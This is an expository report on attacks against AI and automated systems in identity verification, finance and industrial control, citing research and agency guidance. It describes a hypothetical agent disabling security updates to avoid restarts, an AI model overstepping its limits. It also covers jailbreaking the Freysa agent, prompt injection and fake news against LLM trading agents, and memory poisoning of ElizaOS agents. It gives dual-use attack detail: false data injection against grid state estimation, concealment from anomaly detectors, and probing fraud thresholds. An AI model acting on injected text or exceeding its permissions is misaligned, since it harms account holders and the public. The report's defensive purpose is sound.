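A morphed photograph blends two people's faces into one that resembles both. If one of them applies for a passport with it and the authority accepts the picture, both can use the passport. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide for agencies that check photographs, Ngan and Grother (2025) call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Its paper and holograms are real, its details match the official record, and whoever presents it is a live person. Even a cryptographic signature on the passport's chip would only confirm that the authority issued that photograph.

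A blend of two faces works best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race. A border officer who knows neither of them may accept the photograph because it looks enough like the traveller. Face-matching software has a similar weakness because it must accept travellers who have aged or changed their hair since the photograph was taken, and this tolerance can also lead it to accept a photograph that is partly of someone else.

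NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing series of tests, counts a morph as successful if face-matching software matches it to both people whose faces were blended. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan reported in 2026 that over seven years leading developers' software had become much more accurate on ordinary photographs but barely less vulnerable to morphs.

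Separate morph detectors work in two ways. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone. Two-image detectors compare it with a trusted picture of the person, such as one taken at a border gate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs when set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5 per cent of morphs made with techniques developed at the same university. Ngan and Grother's 2025 guide reports that single-image detectors still often do very badly on morphs made by methods they were not trained on. Printing and scanning a photograph can also remove traces of blending.

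Two-image detectors work better on new morphing methods because they rely more on the identity of the faces than on traces of one technique. In 2026, Ngan cited a leading one that caught roughly 72 per cent of morphs and falsely flagged 1 per cent of genuine photographs. If 100 of 1,000,000 travellers carried morphed passports, it would catch about 72 of them but also flag 9,999 honest travellers, so only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. This avoids delaying honest travellers but initially lets people with morphed passports through.

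The figure of 100 is invented, because nobody knows how common morphed passports are. Ngan and Grother say that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work, which probably misses many others. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* mentions people who had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros for morphed passports and sought refugee status in Canada. Ngan and Grother's guide says that agencies could reduce the threat significantly by controlling how the photograph is taken, since morphing depends on applicants supplying their own.

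### Documents for invented people

An impostor who forges the whole document doesn't need to resemble anyone else, because he can print his own photograph beside a stolen or invented name. He can then pass the face match and the liveness check with his real face. Only the document inspection and the search of official records test whether the identity is his. The search should expose an invented person, but a stolen name and date of birth will match the records.

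Automated document inspection can be weak. NIST's guidelines allow it to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. At that limit, the bank with 995,000 genuine applicants would reject documents from 99,500 of them, ten times as many people as its liveness check turned away. The bank would be under pressure to offer rejected applicants a quick alternative, which an impostor could also use.

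The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks about AI-generated documents in November 2024. FinCEN (2024) had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or generated photographs for driving licences and passports. Criminals had opened accounts with such documents and laundered the proceeds of other frauds through those accounts, so the harm extends beyond the banks' own losses.

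Banks often found the fakes by re-checking the application documents. A reverse image search sometimes traced the photograph to an online gallery of generated faces. Unusual account activity, such as money being moved out as soon as it arrived, exposed other cases. FinCEN also describes webcam plug-ins that can show prepared video, and applicants who claim repeated technical problems during a live check and ask to use another means of communication. Because the reports record suspicions and omit fakes that no bank noticed, they cannot show how many forged documents succeed.

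### Cloned voices and deceived employees

Some banks recognise customers by their voices on the telephone. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with an AI-generated copy of his voice, although he also had to supply his date of birth. A telephone check is easier for an impostor to pass than a video check, because it requires no fake face or document, and recordings of many people's voices are available online.

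People are poor at recognising cloned voices too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), volunteers who listened to real and generated speech judged a generated voice to be the same person as the original about 80 per cent of the time, and identified generated voices as generated only about 60 per cent of the time. Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers found that people were right about deepfakes of all kinds 55.5 per cent of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Participants in such experiments know that some of what they see or hear may be fake, but an employee at work may have no such warning.

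Automatic detectors do much worse on deepfakes from the internet than on the collections researchers usually test them on. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024. On a common measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, openly available ones scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. A bank cannot have a forensic analyst check every application, though it could have one check doubtful cases where a lot of money is at stake.

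The Hong Kong video-call fraud of 2024 deceived an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, and involved no automated identity check. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected fraud. His doubts were overcome when he joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right. He made transfers worth about 25 million dollars and discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office.

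The employee was suspicious and sought confirmation face to face, as many organisations would want. This failed because the fraudsters had arranged the call and supplied every face on it. If he had called head office on a number he already had, he would have reached someone they did not control. A bank that refers doubtful applicants to an employee on video has the same weakness, because the employee sees whatever the applicant's device transmits.

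NIST requires staff who verify applicants' identities by video call to learn the signs of manipulated video, such as long delays, lips out of time with the words, and inconsistent skin tone. Staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera. A prerecorded video cannot respond to these requests, and some live face-swapping software may fail when an object covers the face. The tests will need regular revision because developers can update the software to fix those failures.

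### What the standards cover

For years, suppliers could have their products tested against presentation attacks under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, but ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* explains that they had no common method for injection attacks. A perfect result under that standard therefore doesn't show whether a product can detect video that bypasses the camera.

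The European standards body CEN addressed this in November 2024 with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is provisional and initially valid for three years. The Swedish edition followed in February 2026. The specification helps laboratories plan tests of whether a product detects injected material and still accepts genuine users. The scope in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) excludes presentation attacks, so a buyer needs results from both kinds of test. It also excludes evaluating cryptographic hardware, which some products may use to prove that a picture came from a real camera. An international committee has proposed a worldwide standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456.

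NIST's guidelines set requirements for documents, face matching, liveness detection and protection against injection attacks, and define three levels of assurance. The first two allow remote checks, with or without an employee. The third is intended for services that face advanced forgery and deception. It requires the applicant to appear on site before a trained employee, who also records a face picture, fingerprint or other biometric. Many banks and public services moved their checks online to avoid the cost and inconvenience of in-person visits. NIST also accepts documents whose data carry the issuer's digital signature, which software can verify without analyzing a picture of the document.

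## Finance: trading, lending and fraud detection

Banks and investors use models to decide which shares to buy, whom to lend to and which payments to block. Different people gain from manipulating each decision. A trader can profit if other investors' models misprice a share, an applicant gets a loan if the lender's model overestimates his creditworthiness, and a thief keeps the money if the bank's model classifies his payment as genuine. Zeng and colleagues point out that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. They can post a message, place an order or fill in a form without breaking into any system.

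### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. New York time, according to KQED, and the Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent. Reuters estimated that the larger S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion. Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped, and the markets recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

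Investors who sold during those minutes lost money to those who bought from them. The hackers' known aims were political, but anyone who knew of the tweet in advance could have bet on a fall. The people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, an American property company, made such a bet beforehand by taking short positions, which pay off when a share price drops (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

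The market figures combine all orders, so they cannot show how much of the selling in 2013 came from software. According to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, the message never appeared on the AP's own news wire, so comparing the tweet with the wire would have given both people and programs a reason to wait.

### One changed word, a few extra orders

An attacker may be able to mislead a stock-prediction model without a famous account or a false story, by finding wording that the model misreads. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, tested three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall. Because outsiders cannot edit other people's tweets, the researchers added a copy of a genuine tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym. They used the model's gradients to choose the tweet and the word. This reversed 12 to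 20 per cent of the previously correct predictions, depending on the model and the search method, compared with 4.5 to 12 per cent for random changes.

In a two-year trading simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one of the models ended with about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. Few investors would have kept using the model that long, since it lost a quarter of the money even without the attack. The attack added $3,200 in losses, but the attacker would have profited only by making trades that gained from the model's mistakes.

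Attackers can manipulate models more directly through the market data they read. An exchange's order book lists unaccepted offers to buy and sell, and anyone with enough capital can add to it. Some models summarise the book as an average price weighted by the number of shares at each price. If traders offer to buy 100 shares at $9.00 and to sell 100 at $9.02, the average is $9.01. An offer to buy another 100 at $9.00 lowers it to about $9.007, although no shares have been traded.

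In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained models to read one minute of average prices from the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders, and predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. One neural network was right about Ford shares 36.6 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Orders designed to mislead it lowered its accuracy to 7.2 per cent. These orders required about 24,000 dollars of capital on average and made up 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than 2 million dollars lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

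To calculate that attack, a trader would have to know the model and the next minute of market data. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also prepared fixed sequences of orders on one model and tried them on others. The sequences produced the attacker's chosen answer in 12 to 40 per cent of the cases that the second model had predicted correctly before the attack. The attack resembles spoofing, banned in the United States since 2010, in which a trader places orders he means to cancel to fake supply or demand. The optimisation program produced this pattern of orders without being given any information about spoofing.

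The researchers had built these simple models themselves, and the simulation replayed recorded trading, so other traders could not react to the false orders. The attack also barely worked on Nvidia, whose shares were expensive and traded less. The results are therefore only weak evidence that somebody could make money this way.

### Language models that trade

The older models only predicted prices, whereas a trading agent built on a language model reads the news and can place orders itself. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts. It had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

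Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the designs both checked where a news item came from and compared it with other sources. Seven had published code, but none of that code enforced a limit on losses or holdings independently of the language model. The code also could not send orders to an exchange, so the missing limits are partly to be expected in research software. The danger is that a company copies one of these designs and connects it to a broker without adding safeguards.

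Three recent models all sold everything after reading a fake headline about a share they held. They did the same with the false press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex 2.2 billion dollars of market value in 16 minutes.

A second study, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), measured how much an attacker could achieve just by posting in public. The main test used a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini and real data on 15 American shares. Invented news changed the agent's decision in 62 per cent of runs, while prompt injection did so in only 14 per cent. Prompt injection was far more effective in the medical experiments, but here it had to divert the agent from its task, whereas false news worked through the agent's normal task of acting on news. One kind of injection relied on tools that this agent lacked, which slightly exaggerates the gap. Excluding it raises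 the injection rate to 16 per cent.

Two short false reports about company executives changed the decision for all 15 shares in every run. When the researchers removed the signs of authority or urgency from one of them, it no longer changed the decision, although the claim was the same. They tried those edits on only one share, so the result only tentatively suggests a serious flaw in how the agent judges evidence. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the false report's effect, but none of them contradicted it, whereas in 2013 the AP corrected a false report within five minutes.

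Wang and Saxena argue that agents cannot wait for confirmation because the chance to profit from news disappears within minutes. This is true for someone who trades on news, but an investor who plans to hold a share for years loses little by waiting for a second source.

Labelling also affected the results. In most tests the researchers labelled the false news as adversarial, which made one model look immune. The table shows how often 12 false reports changed each model's decision on three shares. The researchers chose these reports because they had worked well on the main agent.

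| Model | Labelled as adversarial | Mixed into ordinary news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

The right-hand column is the better guide because real attackers would not label their posts. In a separate test of five strong attacks, GPT-5, a more capable model, changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases even though the false material was labelled.

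In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of the investor's money and $10,000 of credit, a single false report had little effect on the final balance. The attacker controlled what the agent bought but not how share prices moved afterwards. A sustained campaign of false good news left investors $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one share rose sharply.

To profit, the attacker must hold a position before posting, and the agent's orders must then move the price. One small account will not move the price of a large company's shares. The attack is more attractive when shares are thinly traded or when many agents read the same news with similar models.

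Human review of headlines may not help if the manipulation is invisible. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) studied headlines containing content that a language model reads but a person cannot see. According to Wang and Saxena, these headlines reduced a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

### Loan applicants who adapt to the model

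A loan applicant can influence a model by learning what it rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury", here the lender, and a "Contestant", the applicant. The lender chooses a scoring rule, and the applicant, who knows the rule, may change his details at some cost before he applies. The lender wants to reach the decision that his original details warrant.

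Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant who is 12 points short of the cutoff. If each extra point costs him 50, he spends 600 to reach the cutoff and gains 400. At 100 a point, he would have to spend 1,200, more than the loan is worth to him, so he leaves his application as it is. He breaks even at about 83 a point.

A lender that knows how much applicants must spend to inflate their scores can raise its cutoff to compensate. Suppose each extra point costs 50 and no applicant would spend more than 1,000, which buys 20 points. A lender that wants genuine scores of at least 700 can then set the cutoff at 720. This keeps out people below 700, but an applicant with a genuine 705 must now spend 750 to get a loan he already deserved. If points cost him 100 each, he won't buy the 15 he needs, and the lender loses a good customer.

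Finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal one when the costs have a certain simple structure. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that no small change would improve is hard to find, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. Lenders also have to guess the costs, which can fall quickly. A broker who has learned how to raise scores can sell the method to hundreds of applicants. If he charges 60 a point, the 12 points cost 720 and are once again worth buying. A fraudster who never means to repay gains the whole loan, so he can afford far more points than an honest borrower.

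An applicant can raise his credit score by becoming a safer borrower or by gaming the model. If he pays off a credit card, his score rises and he also becomes more likely to repay. If he borrows money from a friend for a week to make his bank balance look healthier, he is gaming the model, because his score may rise just as much without his becoming a safer borrower.

A lender can check whether a higher credit score reflects a real improvement by comparing default rates later. If people who rose from 700 to 712 default as often as those who stayed at 700, the extra points did not reflect lower risk. If they default as rarely as people who had 712 all along, the improvement was real. The comparison can take years, and it covers only people who received loans, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

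### Fraud and money laundering

Thieves and money launderers can keep testing a bank's defences. Suppose a model blocks transfers from a new account if they exceed a secret limit, set somewhere below 10,000 dollars. An offender who halves the remaining range with each attempt can locate the limit to within about 80 dollars after seven attempts. Real models weigh many features at once, and an offender may lose the account after a blocked transfer, so he would need more attempts and a supply of accounts, perhaps opened under fake identities.

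A model that detects suspicious deposits may well be harder to evade than a published rule, even if a determined offender can eventually learn what it flags. American banks must report cash deposits above 10,000 dollars, so launderers have long split their money into smaller sums. A model that analyzes the pattern of deposits can catch some of this.

A bank often learns about fraud late, because a customer has to notice the payment and report it. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day. The bank therefore gets quick feedback mainly on payments its model has already flagged, and must wait for customers to report other fraud. If reports take 45 days and the bank retrains its model every 30, a new type of fraud can continue for up to 75 days before the bank trains the model to detect it. If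 the bank treats unreported payments as genuine in the meantime, it trains the next version of the model to classify that fraud as normal. Money laundering is harder to learn from, since there may be no victim to complain and a bank that reports a suspicious customer may never hear whether it was right.

Offenders can also poison a model's training data. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that do this gradually to fraud and credit models, over several rounds of retraining. Other attacks target federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing customer data. Each institution sends in changes to the model, and a dishonest one can send harmful changes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that much of this research is hard to reproduce because the data are private, and that many defences have passed only simplified tests.

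False alarms take up the time of analysts who should catch the fraud the model misses. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 1 per cent of the others. Analysts receive 10,890 alarms, of which only 900, or about one in 12, are correct. At five minutes per alarm, the bank would need 113 analysts working eight-hour days. If it has 50, they can spend a little over two minutes on each alarm. Because most alarms are false, the analysts are as tempted to approve cases without a close look as the employee who reviews flagged identity checks.

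### Agents that can move money

An AI agent with access to an account can make a mistaken payment before anyone reviews it. If it pays invoices, for example, an attacker could send it one with false bank details or hidden instructions. The early cases come from cryptocurrency, where software can hold money without a bank and nobody can reverse a transfer.

In November 2024, players of a public game called Freysa paid to send messages to an AI agent instructed not to release the prize money. One player eventually persuaded it to hand over about 47,000 dollars. The organisers had invited the attack, but the agent controlled real money, which its instructions did not protect.

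In March 2025, aixbt, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency, sent a stranger about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000 at the time. Its developer said that an intruder had gained access to the agent's control panel and placed requests there. If so, the thief did not need to manipulate the model. A limit on transfer size would have reduced the loss either way.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated a less visible attack in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). They planted false entries in the stored memory of agents built with ElizaOS, a toolkit popular for cryptocurrency projects, and the agents later sent funds to the wrong recipient. The attacker plants the entries in an earlier conversation, so the user's transfer request may be ordinary.

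### What financial authorities can see

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in 2024 that generative AI could increase fraud and help people spread disinformation in markets. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined how well authorities could monitor such dangers, using 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

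Most of the authorities gathered data on the use of AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. They also defined AI differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Many collected reports of cyber incidents in general, but the FSB found that incidents involving AI can be difficult to identify. Losses from a manipulated credit model could therefore be recorded as ordinary losses or not recorded at all. Somewhat reassuringly, the FSB also found that institutions seemed to be adopting generative AI cautiously and making limited use of it for critical functions.

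The warnings became sharper in 2026. According to Wang and Saxena's review of trading agents, the Bank of England said in the middle of that year that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In August, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the most advanced AI models. His main concern was their effect on cyber risk, and he called for safe release of the models and for institutions that can recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). This cyber risk is a broader danger than the manipulation of a bank's own models.

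The FSB has also consulted on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) reports that the final version of these practices is due later in the year. Better reporting will depend partly on the banks. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model in an emergency or a procedure for reporting its failures.

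## Power, water and industrial control

Models in power stations and waterworks mostly read sensors on the company's own network, so an attacker usually has to break into that network first. But the damage can be greater than at a bank, because operational technology runs physical equipment. A wrong command to a valve, pump or power line can injure people, wreck machinery or cut off a city's water.

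### Where AI enters a plant

Engineers commonly sort a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the office network at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners, including the US National Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, used these levels in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). The table simplifies the examples in that guidance.

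| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying the data from which models learn |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a machine in a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and screens for one process | Warning of early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
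| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, detecting intruders |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. In most of these uses, the model produces a warning or recommendation that an operator can reject. AI comes closest to direct control at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models themselves. Electricity companies also use models to forecast demand, so they can decide in advance which power stations to run.

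The official evidence on adoption is broad but contains few numbers. CISA's examples mix established uses with potential ones. According to CISA, machine learning has served in infrastructure engineering for many years, and suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, so a utility can acquire a model through a routine purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes AI agents as increasingly active in critical infrastructure but gives no figures. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 17 official risk assessments of critical infrastructure, all of which identified uses of AI. These sources are firm evidence that infrastructure operators use AI or plan to, but they do not show how many let it control equipment.

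### False data injection

A grid operator cannot observe the state of a whole grid directly. Meters in substations send readings to a control centre, where a program works out the quantities that determine how power is flowing. Operators use the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. Wrong information about the grid can cause harm even without an attacker. In August 2003, staff at an Ohio utility did not know that their alarm software had failed, and a blackout spread across an area with about 50 million people.

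Engineers call the calculation state estimation. In its simplified form, it uses this equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that make up the grid's state, and e is the list of the meters' small errors. H is a table of numbers, based on the layout of the grid, that converts a state into the readings that state should produce. Because there are usually more readings than unknowns, the program can check the readings against one another. It finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then subtracts the readings that this state should produce (Hx̂) from the real ones. If the differences, or residuals, are too large overall, the program flags the readings as suspect.

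Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can change the estimate without increasing the mismatch. He chooses the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The meters would show exactly these changes if the state had really shifted by c, so the best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c. The residuals stay as they were:

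(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

For example, two equally accurate meters on one line both read 100 megawatts. The only unknown is the flow on the line, so the best estimate is the average of the two readings. The table's last column gives the overall mismatch, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals.

| What the attacker adds | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
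| Nothing | 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 10 to one meter | 110 and 100 | 105 | 5 and −5 | 7.1 |
| 10 to both meters | 110 and 110 | 110 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt and the operator accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the alarm threshold is about 2 megawatts. Changing one meter therefore sets off the alarm, but changing both does not. An attacker who controls only one meter can still exploit the tolerance for small errors by adding 2.7 megawatts to its reading. The mismatch is then 1.9 megawatts, just under the threshold, and the estimate is wrong by 1.35 megawatts.

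A third meter that the attacker cannot reach would expose the attack on the other two. With readings of 110, 110 and 100, the estimate is 106.7 and the mismatch is 8.2. But Liu and colleagues describe a common way of handling such alarms, in which the program discards the reading with the largest residual and recalculates. That would remove the correct reading and leave two false ones that match, so the third meter helps only if somebody finds out why its reading differs.

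In a large grid, each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so an attacker can falsify one quantity by changing the readings of a small share of the meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, changing ten of them was enough to give one quantity a false value the attacker chose.

The paper also describes obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair or outage. Power companies normally keep this information in their control centres. The attacker must also tamper with meters in protected substations or alter their readings before they reach the program. The simplified equation is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

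### Hiding from a learned detector

State estimation uses equations from physics, not machine learning. Detectors that learn from data how a plant's readings normally fit together have the same weakness, because they too check readings only against one another. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, and a large error raises an alarm. An intruder who has already tampered with the pumps can look for false readings that the network rebuilds well enough to avoid an alarm.

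*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests three ways for an intruder to hide an attack from an anomaly detector by falsifying the readings it receives. In a replay attack, the intruder sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. In a white-box attack, the intruder knows the detector and adjusts the readings until they would no longer raise an alarm. In a black-box attack, the intruder trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to turn suspicious readings into plausible ones, without testing them on the real detector, since that could raise the alarm.

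The data came from a simulated water network and from WADI, a water-distribution test bed with real pumps and tanks. The table shows the share of attack moments that the detector flagged.

| Readings under the intruder's control | Method of hiding | Simulated network | WADI test bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | White-box | 14% | 7% |
| All | Black-box | 14% | 31% |
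| Those of one controller | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those of one controller | White-box | 34% | 12% |
| Those of one controller | Black-box | 34% | 36% |

Replaying old readings hides an attack best when the intruder controls all the readings. In further tests on the simulated network, replaying only some of them generally raised more alarms than making no attempt to hide the attack, until the intruder controlled about 40 of the 43. This is because old readings from one tank don't match current readings from the next. The white-box and black-box attacks avoid this problem by producing readings that are consistent with one another. On the WADI data, 16 hours of intercepted readings were enough to train a black-box attack that cut detection to 24 per cent.

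Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at the test bed while they manipulated its equipment in five ways. The detector flagged four of the manipulations when the researchers did not try to hide them, and none when they did. The test showed that an attacker could calculate false readings fast enough, in about 5 milliseconds, but not that he could deliver them, because the researchers simulated the tampering with the readings and gave themselves control of every sensor.

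The percentages are shares of individual moments, so a detector that flags 12 per cent of them may still raise an alarm during a long attack. Even when nobody was hiding anything, the detector missed about a third of the moments on WADI. A utility could block this attack by having each sensor sign its readings cryptographically, but much industrial equipment is decades old and does not support that.

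### Demand forecasts and false weather

An attacker can manipulate electricity demand forecasts from outside the company that uses them, because electricity companies mostly get their weather data from external services. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studies an attacker who can change only the temperatures that a forecasting model reads, within limits meant to avoid suspicion. The attacker does not know the model's parameters, so he either trains a substitute model on similar data or, if a company sells the forecasts as an online service, queries the service and estimates the gradient from the answers.

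In simulations with real demand data, changing the temperatures used to forecast demand by a few degrees was enough to distort plans for the next hours' supply. Chen and colleagues found that a false forecast could be too high, making the company pay for power stations it does not need, or too low, in which case there may not be enough generation ready and the operator may have to cut off some customers.

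*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) found that changing input temperatures by no more than 1 degree Fahrenheit moved the forecast by over 500 megawatts at some hours. With changes of up to 5 degrees, errors in a forecast of Swiss demand exceeded 1,200 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The errors are this large partly because a forecast can use many temperatures at once. If a model adds 25 megawatts for each extra degree in each of 20 hourly temperatures, raising all 20 by one degree adds 500 megawatts.

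An operator comparing two independent weather services might notice a difference of 5 degrees, but a difference of 1 degree would look like ordinary disagreement between forecasters.

The newer paper *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) tests an attack that blocks some of the input data instead of falsifying it. For a common kind of neural network, an optimisation program can calculate which gaps would do the most damage within a given limit. As a defence, the paper proposes adversarial training on examples with such gaps.

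These experiments are several years old and used models the researchers had trained themselves, so their percentages and megawatts are weak evidence about the products utilities buy today. The underlying weakness is less likely to have disappeared. A better model can learn subtler relations between readings, which makes a convincing forgery harder to produce, but it still cannot tell a real plant state from a forgery that reproduces every reading that state would cause.

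### What the agencies ask of operators

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners list manipulation of data, models and software as one of many risks. Others include poor training data, models that become less accurate as a plant changes, decisions nobody can explain, and false alarms that distract operators. The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

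They ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If a utility does choose AI, the plant should preferably send data out to the model without giving the model a permanent connection back in. An attacker who took over the model could then still give operators false advice, but could not use it as a route to the controllers. Among other things, the agencies want operators to:

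- list every AI component and log its inputs and outputs
- test models away from the live plant first
- keep a person involved wherever AI directly influences equipment
- set limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- make suppliers disclose built-in AI and let the operator switch it off.

The advice most directly relevant to false data injection is to train operators to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or their own senses. For example, a mechanic can feel a pump shaking by touching it, and an intruder in the network cannot change what she feels.

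The guidance covers deception in less detail in its main worked example, in which a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely falsify readings to hide a fault until the generator broke down.

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May. The guidance is meant for organisations in general, including critical infrastructure operators, and divides the risks into five groups.

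| Source of risk | What can go wrong | One recommended measure |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | An intruder takes over an agent that has more access than it needs | Give each agent the minimum access, and only for as long as the task lasts |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions at start-up and later acts on outdated ones | Check permission at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts | Set explicit prohibitions that the agent cannot override |
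| Structure | One compromised agent passes false information to others that trust it | Isolate high-risk agents from the rest |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which of several agents caused an error | Log all exchanges between agents, and give agents no means of editing the logs |

In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses. The attacker gains the agent's wide access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step. A reviewer's stolen login can hide an attack in much the same way.

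The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access to critical systems. They also advise that a person approve any action that could do serious harm, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Current practice appears to be less strict, since the same agencies write that agents already support mission-critical work. Human approval also has the weaknesses that the experiments with doctors revealed, especially if the agent supplies the information the person uses to decide. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised human control, including ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

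Both sets of joint guidance are voluntary. Neither measures how much each precaution reduces the risk, so a utility that can afford only some of the precautions has little help in choosing among them.

### Unfinished risk assessments

American officials have not established how large these risks are either. A presidential order of October 2023 required the federal agency responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess that sector's AI risks every year. GAO found that none of the first assessments, due in January 2024, fully covered all six basic steps of risk assessment. Most did not fully identify the risks, including how likely they were. None combined the likelihood of harm with its size, which is necessary to decide which risks to address first, and none fully matched protective measures to risks.

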